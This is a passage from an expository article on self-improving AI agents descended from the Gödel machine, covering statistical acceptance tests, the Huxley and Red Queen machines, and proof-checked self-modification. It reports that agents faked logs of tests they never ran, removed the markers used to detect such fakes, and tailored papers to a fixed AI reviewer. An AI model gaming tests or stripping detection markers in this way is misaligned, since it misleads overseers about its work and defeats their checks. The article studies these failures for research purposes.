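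The system judges a child by its results, so it doesn't need to trust the child's reasoning, and the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. Progress came through experiment, as the critics in 2013 had expected. But a coding benchmark doesn't guarantee that the agent's goals survive a long series of changes, which was the aim of the tiling work.

Sakana AI describes cases in which agents cheated. One faked a log of its code passing tests it never ran, and later treated the log as evidence that the code worked. The researchers then rewarded agents for not faking tool use. In some cases, an agent raised its score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the fakes. They noticed because the archive recorded every change. These are practical examples of a score rising without the improvement it was supposed to measure.

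The Gödel machine gave this project its goal and a rule to replace. The method itself comes mostly from research on evolutionary search.

### Statistical evidence instead of proof

A child can also beat its parent by luck. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept a change only if it passes a statistical test, and they limit the total chance of error across all the tests. For example, we could allow a 2.5% chance of error in the first test and halve it for each test after that. The chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%, however many changes the agent considers. But later tests need stronger evidence and miss more real improvements, and the guarantee covers only the chosen measure of performance.

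Without such a correction, the top scorer among many candidates can look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 agents attempt 60 tasks, and each agent has a 50% chance of solving any given task. The best of them will probably score about 70%, even though they are all equally good. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a higher score on test data is not enough if an agent can keep enlarging the set of candidates it could turn into. That set has to stay limited relative to the amount of data.

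### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine evaluates a change by everything that might follow from it, including later changes. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) find in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, and they try to estimate the longer-term value directly.

They call an agent and all its descendants a clade, a term from biology. The clade-metaproductivity of an agent a, or CMP(a), is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

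CMP(a) = E[max U(b)],

where U(b) is the score of agent b, and b ranges over a and its descendants.

Wang and colleagues prove that an oracle for CMP is enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions about which changes to accept. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Only the score of the final agent matters.
- Repeating a test doesn't change its expected result.
- The machine's axioms fully describe how it will be scored.
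- Proofs cost nothing, while each modification uses one unit of a known budget.

Under these assumptions, the Gödel machine only has to decide whether to continue from the parent or the child. It continues from the child if this leads to a higher expected final score, and otherwise from the parent. For this decision, Wang and colleagues restrict the final choice to the last parent and child, so the CMP of each option is its expected final score. The oracle therefore supplies the two numbers the machine needs to compare.

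This is close to saying that a machine can choose the better of two options given the value of each. The assumptions also remove two features of Schmidhuber's model that make the choice difficult: searching for proofs takes time, and the machine can't restart its life after a mistake.

An oracle for CMP would return an exactly defined quantity, unlike one for the "ideal goodness" of a chess move. We could estimate CMP by repeating the rest of the search many times from the same starting point and averaging the results. If every run has a time limit, this takes only ordinary computation, though far too much to be useful.

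The Huxley machine instead estimates CMP as the share of tests that the clade has passed so far. Suppose an agent has passed 4 of 10 tests, and its two children have passed 7 of 10 and 1 of 10. The estimate is 12/30, or 40%. But CMP depends on the best descendant, not the average one, so the system gives more tests to agents that do well. If the better child goes on to pass 63 of another 90 tests, the estimate rises to 75/120, or 62.5%.

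To choose a parent, the system draws a random number for each agent from a distribution based on its clade's results, and expands the agent with the highest number. Agents with little evidence can therefore still be chosen. The system also decides separately when to create agents and when to test them. With Wang and colleagues' settings, it has created about 55 agents after 800 tests.

They compared it with the Darwin machine and a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). The table's correlations measure how well each method's estimate matches the best score among an agent's descendants, where 1 is a perfect match.

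| | SICA | Darwin | Huxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench: correlation | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| SWE-bench: best score (initially 40%) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| SWE-bench: processor hours | Did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
| Polyglot: correlation | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Polyglot: best score (initially 20.3%) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Polyglot: processor hours | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

The SWE-bench comparison used only 60 tasks, so the Huxley machine's lead over the Darwin machine was just two tasks. The correlations and the shorter running times are better evidence for the method. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent scored 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent.

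*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites a later system that scored 78.3% on the same 60 tasks. That system used a different language model, so its higher score doesn't show that its method of self-improvement is better.

The ideal guided this design, because the estimate is an attempt to measure what the Gödel machine would have proved. This is some support for unbounded analysis. But reinforcement learning also involves valuing an action by what it leads to, so the designers might have had the same idea without the Gödel machine.

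### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

These systems also depend on a fixed test. Alex Iacob, a researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, says that a self-improving agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator improve along with the agent. The name refers to the biological hypothesis that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

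The search runs in stages. In each stage, one fixed evaluator scores all the agents while the system develops possible replacements for that evaluator. At the end of the stage, a new evaluator takes over only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. Because the measure of success is constant within a stage, the Huxley machine's theorem can apply there if its other assumptions hold, but it can't apply across the whole search.

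Errors in choosing evaluators need not build up. If the system estimates each evaluator's accuracy on the fixed examples to within 2 percentage points, the evaluator it chooses is at most 4 points less accurate than the best one available. This limit holds however many times the system replaces its evaluator, as long as earlier evaluators remain available.

A fixed evaluator can be a problem. In one experiment where the AI reviewer never changed, the system learned to tailor its papers to that reviewer so well that the reviewer accepted all 75 in the validation set. In the main experiment, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers by the Red Queen machine's best writer, compared with 21.8% for a system with a fixed evaluator. No human reviewers saw the papers, so this doesn't show that people would have thought them better.

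On DeepSWE, a harder coding benchmark, the Red Queen machine's agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks and the fixed-evaluator system's agent passed 75.0%. There were only 28 held-out tasks, so the difference is again two tasks. It is also unclear how much the improving evaluator contributed. The system replaced its code reviewer eleven times but produced the winning agent after the third replacement. Every reviewer before the final one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests, so their verdicts can't have helped much. Most of the changes affected code that the coder and the reviewer shared, which may explain the gain better.

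Unlike Schmidhuber's design, the Red Queen machine changes its measure of success as it runs. The fixed examples and the scoring procedure remain outside the agents' control, so they can't simply choose an easier test. But if those examples poorly reflect what people want, a better score on them won't correct this.

### Changes that carry proofs

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, returns to the rule that a program may change itself only with a proof. Amin's proposal has three parts: a system to modify, a gate, and a proposer that supplies each change with the evidence the gate requires. The proposer may be a language model. Nobody has to trust it, because in Amin's main example a small program checks every step of the proof.

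This example concerns an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. In its language, (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2, while (2 3 4) initially has no meaning because 2 is not an operation. One proposed change makes a number in that position mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate accepts this change because it comes with a proof that programs that already worked will still give the same results. Another proposal would double every numerical result. The gate rejects it because (+ 1 2) would change from 3 to 6, so no valid proof exists.

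Amin keeps the Gödel machine's requirement of proof but drops its requirement of improvement, so a change can preserve everything that worked before and still be useless. Dropping the second requirement makes the proofs much more practical, because they concern an interpreter with an exact mathematical description and need no axioms about the outside world or future rewards. The example supports the critics who said that a system could restrict itself to changes that are easy to check. Amin traces the approach to self-modifying programming languages and to proof checkers dating from the 1970s, not to the Gödel machine.

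The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise as long as people decide to trust a fixed proof checker, because the system never has to prove that the checker is sound. But Amin's design also allows changes to the gate's own rules. It arranges interpreters in levels, and a change to the rules at one level needs approval from the gate at the level above. Amin lists the proof theory of this kind of repeated self-modification as an open question.
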